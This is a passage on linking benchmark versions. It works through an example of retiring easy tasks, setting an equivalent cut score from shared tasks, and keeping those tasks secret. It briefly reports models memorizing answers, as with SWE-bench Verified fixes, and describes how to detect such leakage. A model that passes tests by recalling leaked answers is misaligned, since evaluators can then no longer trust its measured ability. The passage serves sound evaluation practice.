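In the 100-task example, suppose the evaluator replaces 20 of the tasks that every model solves with 20 harder ones. A model at the old cut of 75 passes the 20 retired tasks and 55 of the 80 tasks that both versions share. The evaluator doesn't know how many of the new tasks it would pass, so the equivalent cut on the new version could be anywhere from 55 to 75.

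Until a model near the cut has run the new tasks, the safest course is to keep judging models by the common tasks, with a cut of 55 out of 80. The evaluator can run the new tasks at the same time and use the results to set a cut on all 100 later. Judging by the common tasks only works if the 80 include the previously unsolved tasks. If the evaluator had retired those as well, only 50 common tasks would remain, and no cut on them would match the old one, because a model with an old score of 75 could pass anywhere from 25 to 50 of them.

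Common tasks also have to stay secret because models can memorize the answers, as they did with fixes on SWE-bench Verified. If models improve much faster on the common tasks than on new tasks that were equally difficult for earlier models, the common tasks have probably leaked, and the evaluator should stop using them to link versions.
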